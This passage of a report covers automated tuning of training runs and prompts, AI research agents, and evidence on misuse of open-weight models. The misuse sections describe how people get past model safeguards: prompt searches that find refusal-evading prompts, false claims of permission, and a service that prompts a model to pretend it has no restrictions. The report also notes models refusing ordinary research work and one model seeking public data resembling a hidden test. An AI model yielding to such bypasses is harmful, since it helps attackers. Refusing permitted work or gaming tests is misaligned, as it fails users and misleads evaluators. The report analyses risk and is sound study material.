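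| Method | Best score, average of three searches | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing from the 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE, a tuning method from 2011, matched the best pure AI agent. The 0.0002 difference between them is far smaller than the variation between repeated searches. When Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, chose the hyperparameters, training runs rarely ran out of memory, but mainly because its choices stayed close to the starting values. Other methods based on the same model failed about as often as random search, even though the model's input included every earlier failure.

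The combined method did best. CMA-ES ran the search, but on 30% of the trials Opus 4.6 received the optimiser's current state and could change its proposal. In one search that used the smaller Qwen model, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 133,143 tokens, and the language model rounded it to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. A numerical optimiser lacks this background knowledge. But when Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the trials, the result was worse than with CMA-ES alone.

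These gains are all small. TPE improved the starting score by about 1.4% after searching for 288 times as long as the run it was tuning. A search that long makes sense only if the settings carry over to a longer run or a larger model, which Ferreira and colleagues did not test. They also used only one task, and Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models.

A fixed list of hyperparameters may also leave out the choices that matter most. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 experiments in which two AI agents designed systems to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture explained 94% of the variation in results, and hyperparameters within an architecture explained 6%. On a second set of videos, architecture explained 75%. Architecture probably explains less of the variation for language-model developers, who mostly start from a proven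 design. Still, an agent that can change the design has more room for improvement than an optimiser that can only adjust 14 hyperparameters.

### Learning from other people's experiments

A search with 300 trials is not feasible for a large model. Guo and colleagues allowed their agent one to five trials. They trained the agent, a small language model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, on four A100s (older data-centre GPUs).

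In one example, the agent had to choose a learning rate for a model with 536 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. Before training, it reasoned that more text called for a higher rate, did not account for the model's size, and picked the highest value available, 0.0055. After training, it considered both and chose 0.00195. The result improved by 0.67%, so in this case even an obviously bad first choice had made the result only slightly worse.

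Guo and colleagues estimate a 3.6-fold saving in GPU-hours over 30 tasks. They estimated how many GPU-hours other methods would need to match their agent's results if they started from nothing on every task. They then compared this with the GPU-hours used once for the small experiments behind the agent, plus a small number for each new task. They had too few test tasks to measure the saving directly, so they extrapolated to 30, and they acknowledge that the result only illustrates how the GPU-hours add up.

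The saving depends on spreading the initial cost over many tasks. If the cost per task is as negligible as Guo and colleagues describe, a 3.6-fold saving at 30 tasks implies that the initial cost equals about eight ordinary searches. A developer who paid that cost to tune only three or four models would spend more than on ordinary searches.

Repeating the experiments behind the agent's training records would take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $3 million at $3 an hour. Other people don't have to repeat them, because Guo and colleagues have published the records in a form that returns the result of a recorded experiment within seconds. A group with four GPUs could train its own agent on the records, at least for models and settings similar to those they cover. Developers of models much larger than seven billion parameters would have to extrapolate or pay for new experiments.

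### Faster training on a cluster

The largest savings on the final training run come from tuning how the cluster carries it out. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses for this. An AI agent starts from a working recipe, measures what is slowing it down, and changes one setting or group of related settings at a time. It might divide the model differently among the chips or stop moving data to ordinary memory. A gain counts only if it exceeds the normal variation between runs, usually 3%.

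Some changes speed up training by altering what the model learns. For example, one option for models made of many specialised sub-networks discards text that would overload one of them. Separate software therefore blocks changes it identifies as harmful and rejects any recipe whose first-step loss differs from the original's by more than 5%. In tests, these checks caught all 29 faulty configurations and all five coding errors that affected the model's predictions. They missed nine errors that affected only later weight updates or barely changed the first loss.

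At Amazon, the system trained models an average of 1.7 times faster than recipes tuned by the company's own experts, and up to 3.9 times faster. These figures come from three models that Fan and colleagues had also used to develop the system, so the gains elsewhere are probably smaller. The gains were 7–26% on four NVIDIA recipes and 0–164% on four models not used to develop the system.

Whether a gain is worth having depends on the length of the run. Tuning GLM-4.5, for example, took 669 GPU-hours and raised speed by 33.9%, which saves about a quarter of the GPU-hours in any later run. The tuning pays for itself if that run would otherwise have taken at least 21 hours on the same 128 GPUs. The last column makes the same calculation for other models:

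| Model | GPUs | Gain in speed | Cost of tuning, GPU-hours | Run length at which tuning pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 | 7.2% | 24 | 44 hours |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 17.4% | 18 | 15 hours |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | 26.4% | 133 | 10 hours |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 | 164.2% | 204 | 5 hours |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 | 33.9% | 669 | 21 hours |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 | 6.8% | 394 | 48 hours |
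| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 | None | 173 | Never |

The gains were largest where the starting recipe had been designed for different conditions. MiniMax-M2's recipe was designed for another kind of training on twice as many chips. The Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral recipes were already tuned for the hardware, so there was little room for improvement. Poor starting recipes are probably more common outside the big companies, so owners of smaller clusters might gain more than Amazon did.

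Here the AI agent easily beat the older optimisers. On MiniMax-M2, the best form of Bayesian optimisation gained 55.5%, about a third of the agent's gain, and used more than twice the GPU-hours. This is consistent with Ferreira and colleagues' results, because their optimisers could learn from hundreds of five-minute trials, whereas a tuner on a large cluster gets a few dozen at most, many of which run out of memory. Fan and colleagues' agent could read the error, work out the cause and adjust several linked settings together. It could also change settings outside the optimisers' list and use notes from earlier tuning at Amazon. In a separate test on two smaller models, the agent did worse without those notes and instructions but still found most of the gain.

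The search can be done without a cluster. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker AMD that measures parts of a model on as few as one GPU and calculates how a whole cluster would perform. Its estimates were within about 10% of measured speeds. In under 30 minutes on one eight-GPU machine, it found a layout for Mixtral-8x22B that was 27% faster than AMD's published one for 32 GPUs. The user still needs the 32 GPUs to benefit. Fan and colleagues found no gain for the same model in their test, and the difference suggests that such percentages depend mostly on how good the starting recipe was.

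Someone with one GPU has no work to divide among chips, although some of the memory settings could still help. A small company could afford to rent eight H100s at about $24 an hour, and at that rate the 18 GPU-hours spent on the search for GPT-OSS-20B would cost $54. The company might not even need to search, because Fan and colleagues have publicly released more than 60 tuned recipes along with their software, though a recipe may lose its advantage on a different cluster.

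### What an AI researcher costs

Choosing experiments well can save more than any of the methods above, because it also saves the researcher's time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight unpublished research tasks, including pretraining, fine-tuning and selecting training data. Each person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results, and the same AI coding agent ran the experiments. Each had one H100 GPU and up to 40 hours of computing.

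The score compares how much computing time two researchers need to reach the same result. A model that needs 20 hours where an expert needs 40 is twice as efficient. Measured against the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

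An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and an average human attempt cost $9,123. Computing accounts for very little of that difference. A model 2.3 times as efficient reaches the expert's result in about 17 hours instead of 40, which saves $57 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. The other $8,800 or so is mostly salary. Someone with one rented GPU and no specialist therefore gains much more from not having to hire one than from a shorter search.

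The models achieved this mainly by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final entries and found no component that was new to the research literature, and the experts' entries had none either. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments could be expensive in a large project, where a change that only seemed to improve a small model might be used in a run that costs millions.

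Two of the best models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused to work on one of the eight tasks even though it was ordinary research. A user with a harmful aim therefore couldn't count on their help.

The tasks were also unusually convenient, because each came with a quick and reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the two models had to build their own tests. The models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested on part of its training data that it had set aside, and those results often predicted the real score badly. Someone who wants a model for a purpose with no ready-made test would face the same problem.

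## What automated prompt tuning adds to an existing model

Tuning a training run is useful only to someone who can train a model. Prompt optimisation works even on closed models, because anyone who can send requests to a model can test different prompts on it.

### How the search works

A prompt can contain instructions, worked examples or both. An optimiser finds good examples by running the model on practice cases, saving the ones the model gets right, and testing different selections of them in the prompt. It finds good instructions in much the same way as Liu and colleagues' method: a second model, the writing model, keeps revising the prompt based on where the prompt failed, until the budget runs out.

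GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the optimiser that later researchers most often use for comparison. In each round, GEPA runs an existing prompt on three practice cases. The writing model receives the prompt, a record of what happened and the scorer's comments, such as a compiler's error message, and writes a revision. If the revision does better on the same three cases, GEPA scores it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.

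The program then chooses which prompt to revise next. If it always revises the prompt with the highest average score, it tends to get stuck, so GEPA also keeps prompts with a mediocre average if they do best on at least one case. It picks among the kept prompts at random, favouring those that do best on more cases. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top scorer.

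Scoring prompts uses most of the model calls. *APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) saves some of them by sorting the test cases during the search. A case is "easy" if the last five prompts tried on it all passed, "hard" if they all failed, and "mixed" otherwise. Two similar prompts will usually both pass an easy case and both fail a hard one, so APEX concentrates on the mixed cases to find out which prompt is better.

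### What it costs to tune a ticket sorter

Suppose a shop wants a model to send each support ticket to billing, delivery, technical help or account access. The shop's first prompt is "Choose the right team for this ticket." Staff have already sorted 250 old tickets by hand. The optimiser uses 50 to look for mistakes and 100 to compare prompts, and the shop holds back the other 100 for a final test.

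In one ticket, a customer writes that the shop charged her twice and that she can't log in. The model labels the ticket "account access", but staff had labeled it "billing". Given this mistake, the writing model adds a rule that tickets about a disputed charge go to billing, whatever else they mention.

| Step | Sorting calls | Writing calls |
|---|---|---|
| Score the first prompt on 100 tickets | 100 | 0 |
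| Run 20 rounds, each testing an old and a new prompt on ten tickets | 400 | 20 |
| Score the new prompts that did better (say, ten of them) on 100 tickets each | 1,000 | 0 |
| Test the first and best prompts on the 100 held-back tickets | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,700 | 20 |

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand short calls cost about $0.17 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and $9.16 with the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash. At those prices, the 1,700 sorting calls would cost $0.29 on the small model. If the larger model does the writing, and each writing call costs ten times as much as a short one, the 20 writing calls would add $1.83, bringing the whole search to about $2.

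The held-back tickets matter because a search can pick a prompt that happens to suit the tickets it was tested on. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the cases used in the search but only 5.2 on new ones. Even the final test is imprecise, since a score from 100 tickets has a standard error of four percentage points if the sorter is right 80% of the time.

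More complicated systems take more compute to tune. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search of 240 trial runs that used about 40 million tokens. The tuned agent then used 32% more tokens on every query, because its new prompt made it retrieve more material.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Many systems link several model calls. The shop's system might first summarise the ticket, then write a search query for the help pages, and then choose a team. If it chooses the wrong team, any of the three prompts could be at fault, and the staff's labels cover only the final choice.

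GEPA takes the prompts in turn, revising one, rerunning the whole system and keeping the change if the final score improves. *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to trace each error to its source. Its optimiser first analyses successful runs to identify what each step contributes. It then describes what is wrong with a bad final answer and infers how each step should have behaved differently.

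In one case, the system was asked where the game *Angry Birds* first launched. It answered "iOS and Maemo devices", but the answer key had New Zealand. Its first step had searched for "Where did the Angry Birds game first launch", which could refer to a device or a country. The optimiser wrote a better query, "In which country was the Angry Birds game first released", and saved it as an example of the correct output for that step. After collecting many such corrections, it could tune the query-writing prompt as if someone had labelled that step's outputs by hand.

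Prompts that are good separately can work badly together, so ADOPT also tests combinations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the full method reached 69% accuracy, compared with 64% without the error tracing and 62% without the search over combinations.

FAPO, Cisco's optimiser, can change the pipeline itself as well as its prompts. An AI agent reads the record of every step and sorts the failures into those that a new prompt could fix and those that it probably couldn't. On HotpotQA, Kassianik and colleagues found 13 answers too wordy for the scorer, eight refusals and 17 wrong answers. An instruction to be brief raised the validation score from 39% to 66%, and a rule to always answer raised it to 70%. The model had often found the right answer already but given it in a form that received no credit.

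### How much the optimisers gain

Average scores from the four studies, in per cent:

| Optimiser | Models and tasks | Search budget | Starting prompts | GEPA | Newer optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3 8B, six tasks | About 3,900 runs per task | 45.2 | 54.9 | – |
| GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, same six tasks | $86 for all six | 53.0 | 65.2 | – |
| APEX | Gemini 2.5 Flash, three tasks | 5,000 scored calls per search | 49.3 | 54.5 | 60.5 |
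| APEX | Gemma 3 27B, same three tasks | 5,000 scored calls per search | 41.2 | 45.1 | 48.0 |
| ADOPT | Qwen2.5-72B, four tasks | 5.5 and 43 million tokens on the two tasks measured | 59.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| FAPO, prompts only | Three models, four tasks | At most 50 versions or ten rounds | 48.6 | 60.4 | 64.7 |
| FAPO, prompts and pipeline | Three models, two tasks | At most 50 versions or ten rounds | 30.0 | 48.5 | 82.3 |

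FAPO's big lead over GEPA comes from the two tasks where it changed the pipeline. For fact-checking, it added more rounds of search, and for a test of following exact instructions, it added ordinary code that enforces the rules. GEPA could change only the wording of prompts, so those comparisons are uneven. With prompts alone, FAPO's average lead was about four points. Its pipeline results varied a lot between repeated tuning runs, because some runs never found the useful change.

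The starting prompts were very plain. One of APEX's was little more than "Answer the question based on the given context." A person with some practice at prompting would start from a better prompt and gain less, so the figures are a better guide to what the tool adds for a beginner.

The gains also look smaller in the chess study, which used more recent models. Lesort and colleagues tested six optimisers on eight models using chess puzzles. Only four models improved significantly with any optimiser. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, while GPT-5.6 Luna did no better with any of the six. Solving more puzzles didn't significantly improve the models' moves in actual play, so even a real gain may be limited to the kind of task used for tuning.

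### Compared with fine-tuning or a larger model

Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, compared four prompt optimisers with four kinds of fine-tuning. These are the best scores of each type for Qwen2.5 7B, an older open-weight model:

| Test | Untuned | Best tuned prompt | Best fine-tuning | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 18.4 | 32.7 | 43.8 | 48.7 |
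| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 51.6 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 78.9 |
| HotpotQA | 19.9 | 43.9 | 45.9 | 55.8 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 36.8 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 92.3 |

Prompts alone produced 56% of the fine-tuning gain on MATH, over 90% on the two question-answering tests, and more than 100% on GSM8K. These figures favour prompts because they use the best optimiser for each test, and no single optimiser was best on all four. The best prompts on GSM8K and CosmosQA also came from optimisers that used a stronger, proprietary model to write them.

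Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reward-based fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B. GEPA averaged 54.9% and fine-tuning 48.9%, although fine-tuning used 24,000 runs per task, about six times as many as GEPA. But some fine-tuning projects use hundreds of thousands of runs, so this is better evidence that prompt tuning needs few runs than that fine-tuning has a lower limit. Fine-tuning scored higher on competition mathematics, 38% to 32%, so in both studies training was ahead on the hardest reasoning.

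A tuned prompt usually doesn't make a small model perform as well as a larger one. In the chess study, the best prompt raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 33.9%, while the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.4% with a plain prompt. That closes about a quarter of the gap, some of which exists because the larger model was also set to reason for longer. There are exceptions. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that a mid-tier model scored 91% on a bracket-matching task with a tuned prompt, compared with 72.5% for a larger model without one. The tuned prompt probably helped so much because bracket matching has a fixed procedure that a prompt can spell out.

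### When the model changes

A prompt tuned for one model doesn't always work on another. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested four prompts that had improved a model's accuracy on the group of cases it handled worst. None of the gains held on two comparable models, and on GPT-4o-mini all four prompts made results worse. *APO-DD* (2026) also reports that some prompts tuned for one small model performed worse than the starting prompt on another.

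A prompt tuned on one model can improve another, but not always. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from tuning on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Lesort and colleagues tried 49 pairings of a prompt with a model it wasn't tuned for, and scores rose in 31 and fell in 16. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

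Newer models may also need less help. In the Cisco tests, GEPA raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by an average of 18 points and the newer GPT-5.4-mini's by 11. Most of the newer model's gain came from two tests on which it scored poorly before tuning, and on one of them it often gave malformed answers. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) suggests that telling an advanced model to reason step by step can be redundant or even disruptive, because its training already covers this.

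A user loses little when a prompt becomes outdated. Running the ticket search again on a new model would cost another $2 or so, and the staff's labels, which took the most work, can be reused.

### What limits a tuned prompt

Most of the skill that prompt tuning requires goes into preparing the test. GEPA's tasks each had between 90 and 450 labelled cases for the search, and Wang and colleagues say that their method relies on representative data and a dependable automatic scorer. Once those exist, the software tunes the prompt automatically, so a beginner can get results that used to take practice, but only on a task that somebody can already mark.

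The other limit is the model's own ability. APEX raised Gemma 3 27B from 80.7% to 93.3% on questions about a document supplied with the prompt. On questions that required the model to recall facts, it scored only 9.4% to 11.5%. Learning only from hard cases can lower scores. When Wang and colleagues used APEX this way on an instruction-following test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.3%, down from 38.5% with the starting prompt.

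Automated tuning can also supply information that the model lacks. GEPA instructs the model that writes the prompts to include specialised facts from the practice cases, in case the model being tuned doesn't know them. FAPO's extra searches bring in facts that the model couldn't have produced however the prompt was reworded. A pipeline can therefore do things that its model can't do alone, but somebody has to supply the information or a source to search.

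Wang and colleagues acknowledge that prompt optimisation is dual use, but argue that models are getting safer, which keeps tools like theirs "securely bounded, regardless of how a prompt is engineered". The claim is sound if it means that a prompt can't create much ability that the model lacks. But the wording of a prompt can affect whether a model refuses, and Kassianik and colleagues note that researchers already use the same kind of search to find prompts that get past safety training.

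The provider of a hosted model can also monitor its users and look for the hundreds or thousands of similar requests that an optimiser sends. How well this works depends on how good the provider's safeguards are and whether it maintains them.

Those safeguards may not hold for a downloaded model, and later, safer releases don't change the copy on the user's machine. The search can also run without a hosted model. When Wang and colleagues used the same model to write the prompts and answer the questions, the open-weight Gemma 3 27B still gained 6.8 points. Someone who runs the whole search privately is limited only by what the downloaded model can do and the information and tools they can add.

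## Whether wider access to capable models leads to more misuse

Someone with a downloaded model and a well-tuned prompt can do things they couldn't do otherwise. How much extra harm this causes depends on what tools they already had and how well the likely victims can protect themselves.

### How to measure marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard method, in six steps, for assessing whether wider access leads to more misuse. The analyst first names a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then estimates how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models, lists the existing defences, and looks for evidence that the models make the harm worse. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions behind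 the answer.

Suppose a gang sends 10,000 scam messages a month, 1% of recipients pay, and each loses $500. The gang takes $50,000. These numbers are invented, as are those that follow. With an open-weight model, the gang sends 30,000 more convincing messages and 1.5% of recipients pay, which would bring in $225,000. But email providers improve their filters and block half the messages, so the gang takes $112,500. The marginal harm, compared with the original $50,000, is $62,500 a month. If the gang could have taken $100,000 with a hosted model and the same filters, then publishing the weights added only $12,500. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, as long as the analyst states which one is being used and doesn't assume that a hosted model's safeguards always work.

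Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats, one of which was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used tools for this for years, defenders could run the same tools on their own code first, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

The other was fake nude images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, but fine-tuning made the harm worse, because people can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and then anyone with a laptop can use it. There were already victims, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They recommended acting against the tuned versions and the sites that spread the images, because the original models are too widespread to withdraw.

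Good evidence of marginal risk is scarce. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they couldn't show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk.

Evidence is scarce partly because nobody can observe the same crime with and without the model. Researchers can instead compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave no significant advantage in finding the information needed for a biological attack. But finding information may not be the hard part, and researchers can't ethically test the rest of an attack. The worst attacks are also too rare to provide useful statistics, and attackers seldom reveal which model they used.

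### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can at least test how dangerous its own model could become. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers had mostly tested whether a released model refuses harmful requests. Those tests reveal little about what happens once other people retrain the model.

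The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't have trained such a model from scratch. The fine-tuning argument is about this kind of group, though this one is much richer than most. The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

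In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. It generally outscored the other open-weight models too, though often only slightly. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Some of its improvement came from answering questions that the released version refused.

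In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made almost no difference. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. This is some of the best evidence against the worry that tuning spreads dangerous capability, because even experts with a large budget couldn't overcome the underlying model's weaknesses.

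Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and the finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Their comparison probably overstated the added risk, because they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which would have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. But they had limited data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got further than they did. They also compared the cybersecurity results only with o3, so the study provides little evidence about whether gpt-oss was a better hacking tool than other open-weight models.

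Even a correct finding of low marginal risk can mislead if everyone relies on it, because each new release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise a score by two points, each one looks harmless, but together they add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning what the model can do regardless of what is already available.

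### How the conclusion has aged

The study compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so its reassuring comparison with o3 soon stopped applying to new releases. When OpenAI published the study, it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

Cybersecurity has changed the most. In October 2026, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. He describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The test is the closest 2026 counterpart to OpenAI's study, but it covers only cybersecurity, and Epoch AI ran it on a model that anyone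 could already download.

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement about software flaws is also dated. They assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, which is now much less certain.

It is harder to tell whether GLM-5.3 has caused more harm than whether it could. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of change and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

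Defenders with AI tools find many flaws before criminals do, so a disclosure doesn't mean an attack has happened. Even the Firefox flaw would have been only one step in an attack, since the attacker would still have had to get people to visit the page. The wave of disclosures suggests that AI is finding flaws much faster, but closed models are finding them too, so we can't use it to measure how much harm open-weight models have added.

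### Small models on ordinary computers

Many harms don't require a model near the frontier. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, analysed the scores of more than 5,000 open models listed by Hugging Face. Each score was an average over six tests of skills such as following instructions, mathematics and reasoning. Puri found that the model size needed to score 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

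That was still a modest score, since the best model on the list reached 52%. Puri also warns that developers may have trained some models to do well on the tests, so their practical abilities may have improved less than their scores. Smaller models are cheaper to run but not always cheaper to train, so the tenfold fall doesn't measure savings from better tuning.

Puri then estimated how much computing four kinds of campaign would need, basing the scale of each on real cases:

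| Campaign | Real case | Work for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to their targets) | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million | About 10,000 emails to 1,000 employees |
| Political disinformation | A network of automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit | About 65,000 posts |
| Fake nude images | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | About 100,000 images |
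| Voice-cloning fraud | Scam calls that imitate a relative or friend | A spoken reply within seconds |

Most of the estimates fit within the capacity of one older Nvidia data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten of the Nvidia chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for even the highest.

Renting a model for the same work is cheap as well. Puri's largest version of the disinformation campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, so writing the posts would have cost $1,200. Puri estimates that a comparable later model cost about a fifteenth as much, or $80 for the whole campaign. At that price, further savings are unlikely to persuade anyone to start a propaganda campaign.

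The simulation measured how much computing was used, not whether the misuse would succeed. It assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are convincing enough, which Puri accepts isn't fully proven. Puri cites some supporting evidence. In one experiment, an open model with seven billion parameters changed people's political views more than a human control group did. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. But the phishing simulation also assumed that the attacker already controlled company email accounts, and getting into those accounts may be the hardest part of the fraud.

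### What real cases show

The influence campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 used ChatGPT, the company's own hosted service. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, some with large audiences.

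Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Real employees apparently wrote much of the Russian centre's research. The Iranian group's batches of AI-written comments, the part that most resembles Puri's simulation, attracted few views or replies. So the harm added by AI may have been modest, though the forged documents could have done more damage than the comments.

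Cases of hacking suggest a bigger effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. A suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. In another case, a criminal broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state hacking teams from individuals.

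None of the hackers in those cases used Anthropic's strongest models, so withholding those models would not have stopped them. Some used digital keys stolen from their victims instead of paying for access. However, Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or new, so we can't infer from them how often AI makes an individual this effective.

Researchers at Cisco's Talos security group found more mixed results in records that AI programs had left on attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that beginners could make working malicious programs, but the programs did little and the beginners couldn't improve them. Skilled attackers got far more out of the same kind of help. The two accounts may differ because Anthropic picked its most striking cases, while the Talos records also include failures.

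Safeguards offered little protection in the Talos records. Attackers could usually get past a refusal by claiming that they had permission. When this didn't work for one attacker, they switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. Wider access to models made misuse easier for that attacker, who didn't have to tune a model themselves.

### What companies can't see

A company can detect misuse of its own service, but not what people do privately with a model they have downloaded. Suppose 100 gangs misuse hosted models and 900 misuse downloaded ones. If companies catch half of the gangs using hosted models, their reports will describe those 50 and none of the 900. The real proportions are unknown, and the reports would look much the same if hardly anyone misused downloaded models.

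Each company also sees only part of what its own users do. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian influence campaign that tried to make its videos with other companies' AI tools. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* reports that a malicious program called CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before selecting its next action, and can keep running if it loses access to one of them.

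A leak has given outsiders a rare view of an open-weight model in criminal use. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University studied the code of a "hacker AI" service, one of several that charge between $60 and $700. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service ran on an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral. The service prompted the model to pretend that it had no restrictions and drew its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. The attack features it advertised didn't exist.

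More than 4,000 people had registered for the service, but only about 200 had paid. This is evidence of demand for unrestricted models. It also suggests that some of the buyers knew little about them, since they paid for something they could have downloaded for free. It is much weaker evidence about competent attackers, who don't need such a service and leave no customer records.

### Where cheaper tuning would matter

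Whether cheaper tuning adds to a harm depends on what currently limits attackers. Spam, simple fraud and mass propaganda depend mostly on volume and price. If messages get cheaper or more convincing, criminals can reach more victims straight away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and "less obviously non-native".

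Wider access to models has probably increased this kind of misuse, though it is unclear by how much. Puri cites a security company's report that phishing rose by 1,265% between October 2022 and September 2023, a period in which AI chatbots spread quickly. The timing is consistent with chatbots causing the rise but doesn't prove it, and the figure covers all phishing, whether or not AI wrote it.

Cheaper tuning can't save these criminals much money, because running a model already costs them so little, but it could make their messages more effective. If a tuned prompt persuaded 10% more people to pay the hypothetical gang, its monthly takings would rise from $112,500 to $123,750. That would be a real increase in harm, though the gang could get some of the extra money without a tuner by sending several versions of a message and keeping the one that earned the most.

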